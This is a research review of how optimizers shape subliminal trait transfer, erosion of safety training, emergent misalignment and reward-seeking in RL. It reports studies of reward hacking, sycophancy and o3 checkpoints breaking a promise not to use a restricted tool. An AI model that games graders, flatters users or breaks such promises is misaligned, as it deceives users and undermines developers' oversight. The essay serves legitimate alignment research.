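A teacher that moves far from the shared start should be harder to copy. For example, a teacher and student might each have one weight w, starting at zero, and output sin(w), with the student trained by gradient flow to match the teacher's output. If the teacher moves to 0.5, the student also reaches 0.5. If the teacher moves to 2, the student stops at 1.14, where its output already matches the teacher's. If the teacher moves to 4, its output is negative, so the student moves in the wrong direction, to −0.86.

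Zhang and Chen found the corresponding pattern in digit classifiers and in simulated quantum networks, which were their main subject. As they raised the teacher's learning rate, students at first became more accurate, because the teacher was better and its outputs carried a clearer signal. Students got worse once the teacher had moved very far.

They also tested how much of the teacher's change shows up in the outputs the student imitates. They trained a teacher on images of digits and clothing, then taught it to confuse trousers with sandals. The student imitated only the digit outputs. In a narrow one-layer network, the student picked up the confusion at about 41% of the teacher's rate, with wide variation between runs. In small convolutional networks, it hardly picked it up at all. A first-order estimate of how much of the change was visible in the digit outputs gave 11% for the narrow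 network and almost nothing for the convolutional ones, so it ranked them correctly but underestimated the effect in the narrow network.

### A steering vector as the carrier

A teacher that gets its preference from a prompt has the same weights as the student, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the student copies a steering vector, a direction that shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activations. They computed the teacher's vector by averaging the change that the prompt causes in those activations. Adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a bias weight, so if the proposal is right, the prompted teacher behaves much like a model with slightly different weights, and the one-step argument becomes relevant again.

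The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, and 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher prompted to love cats or to have some other trait. The students were trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze each weight matrix W₀ and add a multiple of BA, the product of two thin trainable matrices. The rank, here 8, limits how many independent directions the change can use. After two epochs with AdamW, students of the cat-loving teacher named cats as their favorite animal 68% of the time, compared with 2% for the original model.

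During fine-tuning, the shift in the student's activations became increasingly aligned with the teacher's vector. Hardly any preference transferred when Blank and colleagues removed that vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, but the preference transferred when they used the vector in place of the prompt. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of the trait. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. Subliminal learning failed for the four animals, out of 16, whose vectors could not make the original model prefer them. Blank and colleagues do not claim that the vector accounts for the whole effect.

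Plain SGD did not transfer the preference, even with the learning rate adjusted so that SGD ended at about the same training loss as Adam. This is surprising, because the theorem is about gradient descent, and Cloud and colleagues had found that a small digit classifier can learn subliminally from a single SGD step.

Blank and colleagues attribute the failure to outlier gradients. On the teacher's data, the gradient has a small but consistent component along the steering vector. A small fraction of the adapter weights have much larger gradients and dominate the update under SGD. Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, so these weights no longer dominate. To test this explanation, they froze the tenth of the weights to which Adam gives the smallest steps, which are the ones with the largest gradients, and trained the rest with a common step size. The preference then transferred without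 any adaptive scaling during the run.

SGD can reach a low loss without learning the trait. Suppose the loss has only two directions, an outlier direction with curvature 100 and a trait direction with curvature 0.01, and the student starts at distance 1 from the minimum along each. SGD is stable only for a learning rate η below 0.02. After 100 steps at η = 0.019, it has removed 99.99% of the loss but covered only 2% of the distance along the trait direction. More steps would fix this without adaptive scaling, as would a higher learning rate if the outlier curvature were lower.

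In Qwen, Llama and OLMo models of similar size, Blank and colleagues found that full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, did not transfer the trait either. When they gave the teacher a steering vector instead of a prompt, students learned the vector under full fine-tuning, but less strongly and less consistently than with adapters. They suggest that the same process operates in both cases but is too weak to notice when the teacher has only a prompt.

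### Disagreement about the optimizer and the adapter

Two other studies contradict parts of this account. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also reports no transfer under full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, but with adapters it reports about as much transfer with SGD and Muon as with AdamW. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce the SGD result with the same settings and could not. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer with SGD, both with adapters and under full fine-tuning, in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model without chat training.

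| Study | Model | Plain SGD with adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and two others | no transfer | no transfer |
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | similar to AdamW | no transfer |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia-160M | transfer | transfer, with SGD |

Tang and colleagues needed a much higher learning rate for SGD than for Adam, as the example with two curvatures would suggest. So an adaptive optimizer makes the effect easier to obtain but is not necessary in general. The conflict over Qwen remains unresolved.

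The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it rises and then falls as adapter rank increases. In Qwen, the cat preference was 39% at rank 8 and 1% at rank 256, while the owl preference peaked at 21% at rank 64. No first-order argument so far predicts the best rank. A student with a rank-32 adapter named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but 13% of the time with no system prompt. The random seed used to generate the numbers also mattered much more than the training seed, so experiments that reuse one dataset can make the effect look more reliable than it is.

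Shared starting weights are not strictly necessary either. Across many training settings, Tang and colleagues compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When the student started from the same weights as the teacher, 97% of runs ended with a stronger preference than any control. With different starting weights and a different order of pretraining data, 19% did, and the typical increase in those runs was under one percentage point. This is consistent with the theorem, which only makes shared weights a sufficient condition. How often each number appears may partly explain why the preference can transfer without them. In Pythia models, artificial lists that matched only the teacher's number frequencies kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, and a model with different weights could presumably learn from such frequencies too.

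Studies also disagree about the steering vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that, in Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students of steered teachers imitate the vector but students of prompted teachers do not. In the example shown, the students of prompted teachers still acquire the preference at least as well. The two studies measured different things, which may explain some of the conflict. Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the teacher's own prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on data from prompted teachers.

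### Losing safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and later fine-tuning can weaken this training even when the new data are harmless. To first order, a gradient descent step on the new task changes the safety loss by −η∇L_task·∇L_safety, so safety suffers when the two gradients disagree. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) estimates the product by moving the weights a small distance ε along the safety gradient and measuring the effect on the task:

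∇L_task·∇L_safety ≈ [L_task(w + ε∇L_safety) − L_task(w)]/ε

Its method then uses this estimate to find updates that do less damage to safety.

Whether a fine-tuning step affects safety depends on the optimizer. If the task gradient is (2, 1) and the safety gradient is (1, −2), the two are perpendicular, and a small gradient descent step leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. A sign descent step moves both weights by −η and raises the safety loss by about η. Adam also rescales each weight's gradient, so a method that protects safety by keeping gradients perpendicular can fail under Adam unless it applies the condition to the rescaled update. Similarly, in unlearning, which fine-tunes a model to remove particular knowledge while keeping the rest, a step that spares other knowledge under SGD may damage it under Adam. This argument relies only on the update rules and doesn't show how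 large the difference is in a language model.

Kim and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) that poor choices of settings such as learning rate and batch size cause much of the safety loss that people had blamed on fine-tuning itself. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned models on unusual but harmless examples from Dolly, a dataset of instructions and answers. Harmfulness rose as the learning rate increased above 0.00005, then leveled off. With 100 examples, it was highest at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

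The effect of the learning rate may not come from finite step size. At a fixed number of steps, a higher rate also takes the model further along the gradient-flow path, so a fair test would compare runs with equal η × steps, or with equal performance on the new task. Distance alone has more trouble explaining why harmfulness peaks at an intermediate batch size. If every run makes the same number of passes over the data, smaller batches mean more steps and therefore more distance, so harmfulness should have kept rising as the batches shrank.

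Finite steps cause a clearer problem at the start of training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes a fine-tuning loss that protects a model by resisting large changes to its outputs. At the first step the model has not changed yet, so the gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. A few full-size steps could then break the safety training before the protection takes effect. The paper therefore raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps.

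Gradient flow would not have this problem, because the resistance would build up as soon as the model began to move. Suppose fine-tuning pushes a single weight x with force g, and the protection adds a penalty of ½Kx². Under the flow, x rises from zero toward g/K and never passes it. The first gradient descent step lands at ηg, which is 50% past g/K if ηK = 1.5. Adam's first step is about η however small the gradient is, so it can overshoot even when the push is weak.

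### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task can also change a model's general behavior. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nief and colleagues cite work that found it across several model families, sizes and training settings, so it seems more robust than subliminal learning. Because the data are openly harmful, the gradient toward misaligned behavior may also be much stronger than the trace that an owl prompt leaves in a list of numbers.

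It is not yet clear how much the optimizer or the step size matters here. Blank and colleagues cite evidence that emergent misalignment, too, corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. If outlier gradients keep SGD from learning such directions, SGD might produce less emergent misalignment than Adam at the same training loss. One could test this by training on the same insecure code with SGD, Adam and Muon, matching the runs on how well they learned to write it, and comparing their answers to unrelated questions. Runs matched only on learning rate would be hard to compare, because the same value produces updates of very different sizes in the three optimizers.

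### Fine-tuning an Adam model with Muon

Most openly available models were pretrained with Adam, but some recent large ones, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, were pretrained with Muon. Someone who fine-tunes one of these models may therefore use a different optimizer from its developers. To test the effect of this mismatch, Qu, Huang and Horvath (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026) pretrained two copies of a 561-million-weight language model, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text. The table gives the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning.

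| Fine-tuning method | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| All weights, Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Rank-8 adapter, Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Rank-8 adapter, Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

The matching optimizer did better in both columns. Using Adam to fine-tune all the weights of the Muon model did more than twice as much harm as using Muon on the Adam model. Qu and colleagues tried a range of learning rates for each combination. The best rate was lower for mismatched optimizers, but even at that rate they did worse than matched ones.

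They trace the problem to the norms that the two optimizers favor, the max-norm for Adam and the spectral norm for Muon. They prove that in linear regression with one example, starting from zero, sign descent and Muon reach the exact fits that are smallest in these norms. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the target is 1. Sign descent ends at weights of (0.25, 0.25), which give an output of zero on another input, (1, −1). If fine-tuning then raises the target to 2, sign descent moves the weights to (0.5, 0.5), and the output on (1, −1) stays at zero. If Muon does the fine-tuning, it moves the weights to (0.55, 0.35), which also fits the new target but changes the output on (1, −1) to 0.2, and smaller steps do not remove this change.

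In a larger model, such changes would appear as forgetting. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam, on mathematics and on programming in separate runs. They then tested the mathematics models on commonsense questions, on which the original model had averaged 63.5%.

| Fine-tuning method | Math problems solved | Programs correct | Commonsense score after math training |
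|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, Adam | 61.7% | 35.6% | 56.8% |
| All weights, Muon | 57.4% | 34.4% | 55.4% |
| Rank-8 adapter, Adam | 59.6% | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| Rank-8 adapter, Muon | 59.6% | 29.5% | 56.9% |

In full fine-tuning, models trained with Muon learned less mathematics than those trained with Adam and forgot more. On the mathematics and programming tasks, Muon also moved the weights about six to seven times as far from their pretrained values as Adam did, measured by cosine distance. The assumption that fine-tuning stays close to its starting point is therefore less reliable for full fine-tuning with Muon. On a third task, general instructions, Muon moved the weights less than Adam did, and the two optimizers scored about the same.

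Low-rank adapters closed the gap between Muon and Adam in mathematics. Qu and colleagues explain that an adapter leaves the pretrained weights in place and restricts the update to a few directions, which limits how much a mismatched optimizer can disturb the model. In the regression model, their bound on the extra disturbance grows with the adapter's rank and vanishes at rank 1. Consistent with this bound, Muon kept up with Adam in mathematics at low and moderate ranks but fell behind at high ones. However, half of the gap closed because Adam scored worse with adapters, and in programming both optimizers did much worse with adapters than without.

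The constraint explanation also does not fit all of the evidence on forgetting. At a fixed learning rate, forgetting with Muon fell as the adapter rank increased to about 32 to 64, then rose. If a tighter constraint always protected what the model already knew, forgetting would have risen with rank from the start, as it did with Adam.

Qu and colleagues measured the loss of commonsense skills but did not test refusals. If safety training is as easy to disturb, fine-tuning with a different optimizer from the one used in pretraining could weaken it, even when the new data are harmless and the model learns the new task well. Developers who switch optimizers would then need to repeat their safety tests, even if they had already tested a version fine-tuned with the original optimizer.

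## Reinforcement learning: which traits spread

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a language model on its own outputs. The model answers a prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Any trait that high-scoring answers tend to share should then become more common, whether or not the grader looks for it. Several recent arguments about AI behavior start from this selection picture, including one that RL will produce models that pursue their grader's approval. The picture doesn't specify how fast a trait spreads, which depends on the update rule.

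### The speed of a rare trait

Suppose a model has two possible outputs, and the one with some trait earns Δ more reward. The model produces that output with probability p, and x = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds. By the chain rule, p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as x.

In a softmax policy each output has its own logit, and x is the difference between the two. The average reward is a constant plus pΔ, so its slope is p(1 − p)Δ in the first logit and minus that in the second. Plain policy gradient, which follows these slopes, raises x at the rate 2p(1 − p)Δ. In continuous time this gives

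dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ

Natural policy gradient measures the length of a step by how much it changes the output probabilities instead of the logits. The log-odds then rise at the constant rate Δ, so

dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

This is the replicator equation, which describes how a fitter type spreads through a population. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some softmax policy-gradient methods follow it. The plain version above does not. With the same learning rate, natural policy gradient is about 50 times faster than plain policy gradient at p = 0.01, but only twice as fast at p = 0.5. Because the ratio changes with p, no single change of learning rate can make the two agree.

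Two more rules are closer to those used in practice. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, moves both logits at a fixed speed. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a large group, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p))·Δ here. The table shows how long each rule takes to bring p to 50%. The learning rate rescales each row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

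| Rule | dp/dt | From 1%, Δ = 1 | From 0.1%, Δ = 1 | From 1%, Δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient | p(1 − p)Δ | 4.6 | 6.9 | 46 |
| Plain policy gradient | 2p²(1 − p)²Δ | 54 | 506 | 541 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2[p(1 − p)]^(3/2) | 9.8 | 31.6 | 9.8 |
| Sign descent | 2p(1 − p) | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

Making the trait ten times rarer slows plain policy gradient by a factor of about nine, but natural policy gradient by a factor of only 1.5. Under the last two rules, a trait with a tiny advantage spreads as fast as one with a large advantage, but only if nothing else affects the reward. In real training, other differences between answers add to the standard deviation and to the gradient noise, so the size of the advantage matters again.

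Finite steps cause few problems here as long as the gradient is exact, because every step raises the better output's probability and there is no minimum to overshoot. Sampling is a bigger problem. An output with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight, so a rare trait gets occasional large updates instead of steady small ones. GRPO makes these updates even larger by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A success gets a weight of 2.6 if it is the only one in a group of eight, compared with 1 if half the group succeeds.

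All these formulas treat the logits as free parameters. But a language model computes its logits from shared weights, so an update to one output also changes others. The formulas are therefore at best a rough guide.

### Traits the reward ignores

The update rule matters even more when two traits earn the same reward. In July 2026, Geodesic, an alignment research group, studied this case with a softmax policy over three outputs, two of them equally good. Under plain policy gradient, each output's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). The two good outputs have the same advantage, so the more common one's logit grows faster. Geodesic proved that in continuous time, the ratio of its probability to the other good output's keeps rising.

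For example, suppose the two good outputs start at 2% and 1%, and the other 97% fail. By the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, plain policy gradient has raised the first to 97% and the second to only 2%, changing their ratio from 2 to 1 to 50 to 1. Natural policy gradient would end at 66% and 33%, because it changes the ratio of two outputs only if their rewards differ. Sign descent would also keep the ratio at 2 to 1. So the "rich get richer" effect comes from plain policy gradient on a softmax, not from selection in general. Geodesic lists other parameterizations as an open question.

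Sampling can create a difference between outputs that start out equally likely. When Geodesic started the two good outputs at equal probabilities and drew a finite number of samples per step, runs drifted toward one or the other depending on what they sampled early. The final mixtures varied more when steps were large and batches were small.

Geodesic also applied the model to motivations. An aligned and a misaligned motivation can lead to identical behavior in training, so both earn the same reward, as in the counting arguments. Under plain policy gradient, whichever motivation was more common at the start comes to dominate, and the training curves look the same either way. Under natural policy gradient, the initial split would persist, so the trained model would still act on the rarer motivation some of the time. Geodesic presents these as toy models and does not claim they prove anything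 about language models.

A trait can even become rarer while it earns the highest reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, an honest attempt at a task earns 0.8 on average and a hack always earns 1. Suppose outputs are currently 70% honest attempts, 1% hacks and 29% failures. The average reward is 0.57, so honest attempts and hacks both have a positive advantage. Plain policy gradient raises the honest logit so much faster than the hack logit that the hack's probability falls at a relative rate of about 6% per unit of time, whereas natural policy gradient would raise it at 43%.

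In this model, the hack always comes to dominate eventually under the continuous-time dynamics. But under plain policy gradient, the time this takes is roughly inversely proportional to the probability the hack has fallen to, so a run can easily end first. Sampling also makes a good starting point less reliable. With large steps and small batches, some runs settled on the hack early, although the exact flow from the same starting point led to the honest solution in the same number of steps.

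### The Price equation

A different approach drops the update rule altogether. Let P(a) be the probability of output a before a step and P′(a) its probability afterwards, and let ω(a) = P′(a)/P(a). Let s(a) be a fixed score for some trait, such as 1 if the answer is flattering and 0 if it isn't. The average of s after the step is the sum of P′s, which equals the average of ωs before the step. The average of ω is 1, because the new probabilities add up to 1. The change in the average trait is therefore

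average(ωs) − average(s) = average(ωs) − average(ω)·average(s) = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance. This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. It holds for a step of any size and for any optimizer, provided that no output goes from zero probability to a positive one. If the score itself can change, as it can for a trait measured inside the network, there is a second term, the average of ω times the change in s.

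Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct answers are flattering but only 20% of the wrong ones are. A training step raises the share of correct answers to 70% without changing the share of flattering answers within each group. Then ω is 1.4 for correct answers and 0.6 for wrong ones, the covariance between ω and flattery is 0.08, and flattery rises from 40% to 48% even though the grader checks only correctness. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this kind of change trait hitchhiking.

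The first test used a table of probabilities for 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. Reward depended on a hidden quality. A separate trait had no effect on reward but correlated with that quality to varying degrees. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. The Price equation reproduced the curves, which was guaranteed because the whole table could be enumerated exactly.

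The second test measured sycophancy in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Soubki and colleagues trained the model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts included a user's suggested answer, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it than when the user suggested a different wrong one. After 100 updates, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. For models trained with less accurate suggestions, or none, the effect was near zero.

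To estimate the covariance at each step, they sampled answers from the model before the update and computed the probability of the same answers after it. Averaged over three runs, the summed estimates were within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition. Here, though, following the suggestions raised the reward directly, rather than just accompanying another trait that did, because copying a usually correct suggestion helps a model that is bad at arithmetic.

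In the third test, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-weight model during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, so the features' response to a given text could not change. Estimated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start mostly became more active, and those that correlated negatively mostly became less active. Both groups leveled off after three to five updates, while accuracy kept improving. The initial correlation gave the direction of the change but not its size.

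These results show that sampling can estimate the covariance well in small models, but they are weaker evidence about why traits spread. For a fixed output trait, the covariance equals the whole change, so every untargeted trait that changes counts as having hitchhiked under the definition Soubki and colleagues use. The two would also be equal if the change came from a side effect of shared weights, like the one behind subliminal learning, rather than from any link with reward.

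The equation also can't be used by itself to forecast anything, as Soubki and colleagues say. Computing ω requires the updated model, so predicting it requires knowing how the optimizer turns rewards into new probabilities. For a small step of natural policy gradient, ω − 1 is proportional to the advantage, so a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reward. For plain policy gradient on a table of logits, the relevant quantity is the advantage times the output's probability, which is how the hack above could become less common despite its high reward. It is therefore a theorem that traits correlated with reward become more common under small steps of natural policy gradient, and a reasonable guess that they do under other update rules.

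Random sampling can also miss rare traits. In the sycophancy test, each estimate used 1,024 answers per version of the suggestion. A trait present in one answer in 10,000 would be missing from about 90% of samples of that size, and a large step could multiply its frequency without changing the estimate. An auditor would probably have to search for a rare dangerous trait deliberately instead of relying on random samples.

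### Why diverse training might favor reward-seeking

The 2026 essay *Physics of RL* tries to predict when RL will select for reward-seeking, which it loosely defines as a habit of reasoning about how to get reward and acting on that reasoning. A model could also learn good behavior separately for each task without thinking about reward, an ability the essay calls local skill.

The essay describes training with a differential equation that resembles the replicator equation. It separates the model's skill at a task when thinking about reward from its skill when not thinking about reward. Both kinds of skill improve with use and can eventually reach the same maximum, and what the model learns in one environment transfers partly to others. The essay also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward does not help the model do it while thinking about reward, though it describes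 this assumption as unrealistic.

In a single environment, reward-seeking comes to dominate if it starts out more effective and local skill doesn't catch up in time, or if it improves faster. Adding environments can favor reward-seeking, because a habit that works in all of them is reinforced in each, while local skills have to be learned one by one. If reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers at least as well as local skill, the model predicts that it will dominate given enough different environments, however rare it was at first. The number of environments needed rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

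The shape of that line probably depends on the update rule. Suppose local skill closes the gap after a fixed time, and reward-seeking spreads at a speed proportional to the number of environments. The waiting times in the table then imply that if reward-seeking starts at a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, it needs about nine times as many environments to spread in that time under plain policy gradient, but only 1.5 times as many under natural policy gradient. The first relationship is close to a power law, which is a straight line on such a plot, and the second is logarithmic. This rough estimate suggests that the optimizer could change how much a low starting rate protects against reward-seeking.

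*Physics of RL* does not test any of this on language models. Its simulations solve the equation in small time steps, without sampled outputs or an adaptive optimizer. It proposes experiments in which researchers would set the initial skill gap themselves and measure how well each habit transfers. One commenter objected that the model includes no penalty for reasoning about reward. If such reasoning mostly relies on local skill, training that skill directly might work better.

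Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Arguments about these pressures have so far been mostly qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers compare and test them. Van der Weij and colleagues report verifying it on several models and RL pipelines, so it has more empirical support than the toy model. Agreement across pipelines would be most informative about optimizers if the pipelines used different update rules but the same starting model and environments.

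### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

A reward-seeking model is hard to distinguish from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes. They fine-tune one copy on thousands of invented documents implying that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly prefers.

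They applied this to checkpoints from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that trained capabilities without any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users, developers or a fictional EU law rose during the run, although the trend's strength varied between evaluations. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the rise occurred only because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better.

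The clearest result concerns honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards task completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

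Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models with known dispositions. On short Python tasks, it identified which authority each of three models had learned to please. In a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports a much smaller effect in a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5.

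The result has not carried over to the one open model on which someone is known to have tried the method. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) applied it to Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with automatically checked answers, and found no increase in reward-seeking.

The optimizer could affect this disagreement in two ways. First, it could change how quickly a rare habit spreads. If reasoning about the grader was rarer in Olmo at the start, or its RL run was shorter, the habit may not have had time to take over, and the update rule determines how much either difference matters. Second, it could affect the measurement, because the beliefs are instilled by fine-tuning and the choice of optimizer can affect what fine-tuning transfers. If the documents barely changed Olmo's beliefs, the gap would be small even if Olmo were a reward-seeker.

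There are simpler explanations, though. The two models differ in their training environments and abilities, and a less capable model may represent the concept of a grader less precisely. Both studies compared checkpoints within a training run, so neither can isolate the optimizer's effect.

An experiment on Olmo could test whether the optimizer affects how much reward-seeking RL produces. It would first measure how often the checkpoint from before RL reasons about its grader, then run the same RL from that checkpoint with SGD, AdamW and Muon, using several random seeds for each and stopping every run at the same average reward. The belief fine-tuning would use identical settings for every run, with a check that the models believed the documents equally well. If the grader gap differed more between optimizers than between seeds, forecasts of reward-seeking would need to take the update rule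 into account. If all the gaps stayed near zero, the next experiment would vary the diversity of the environments.
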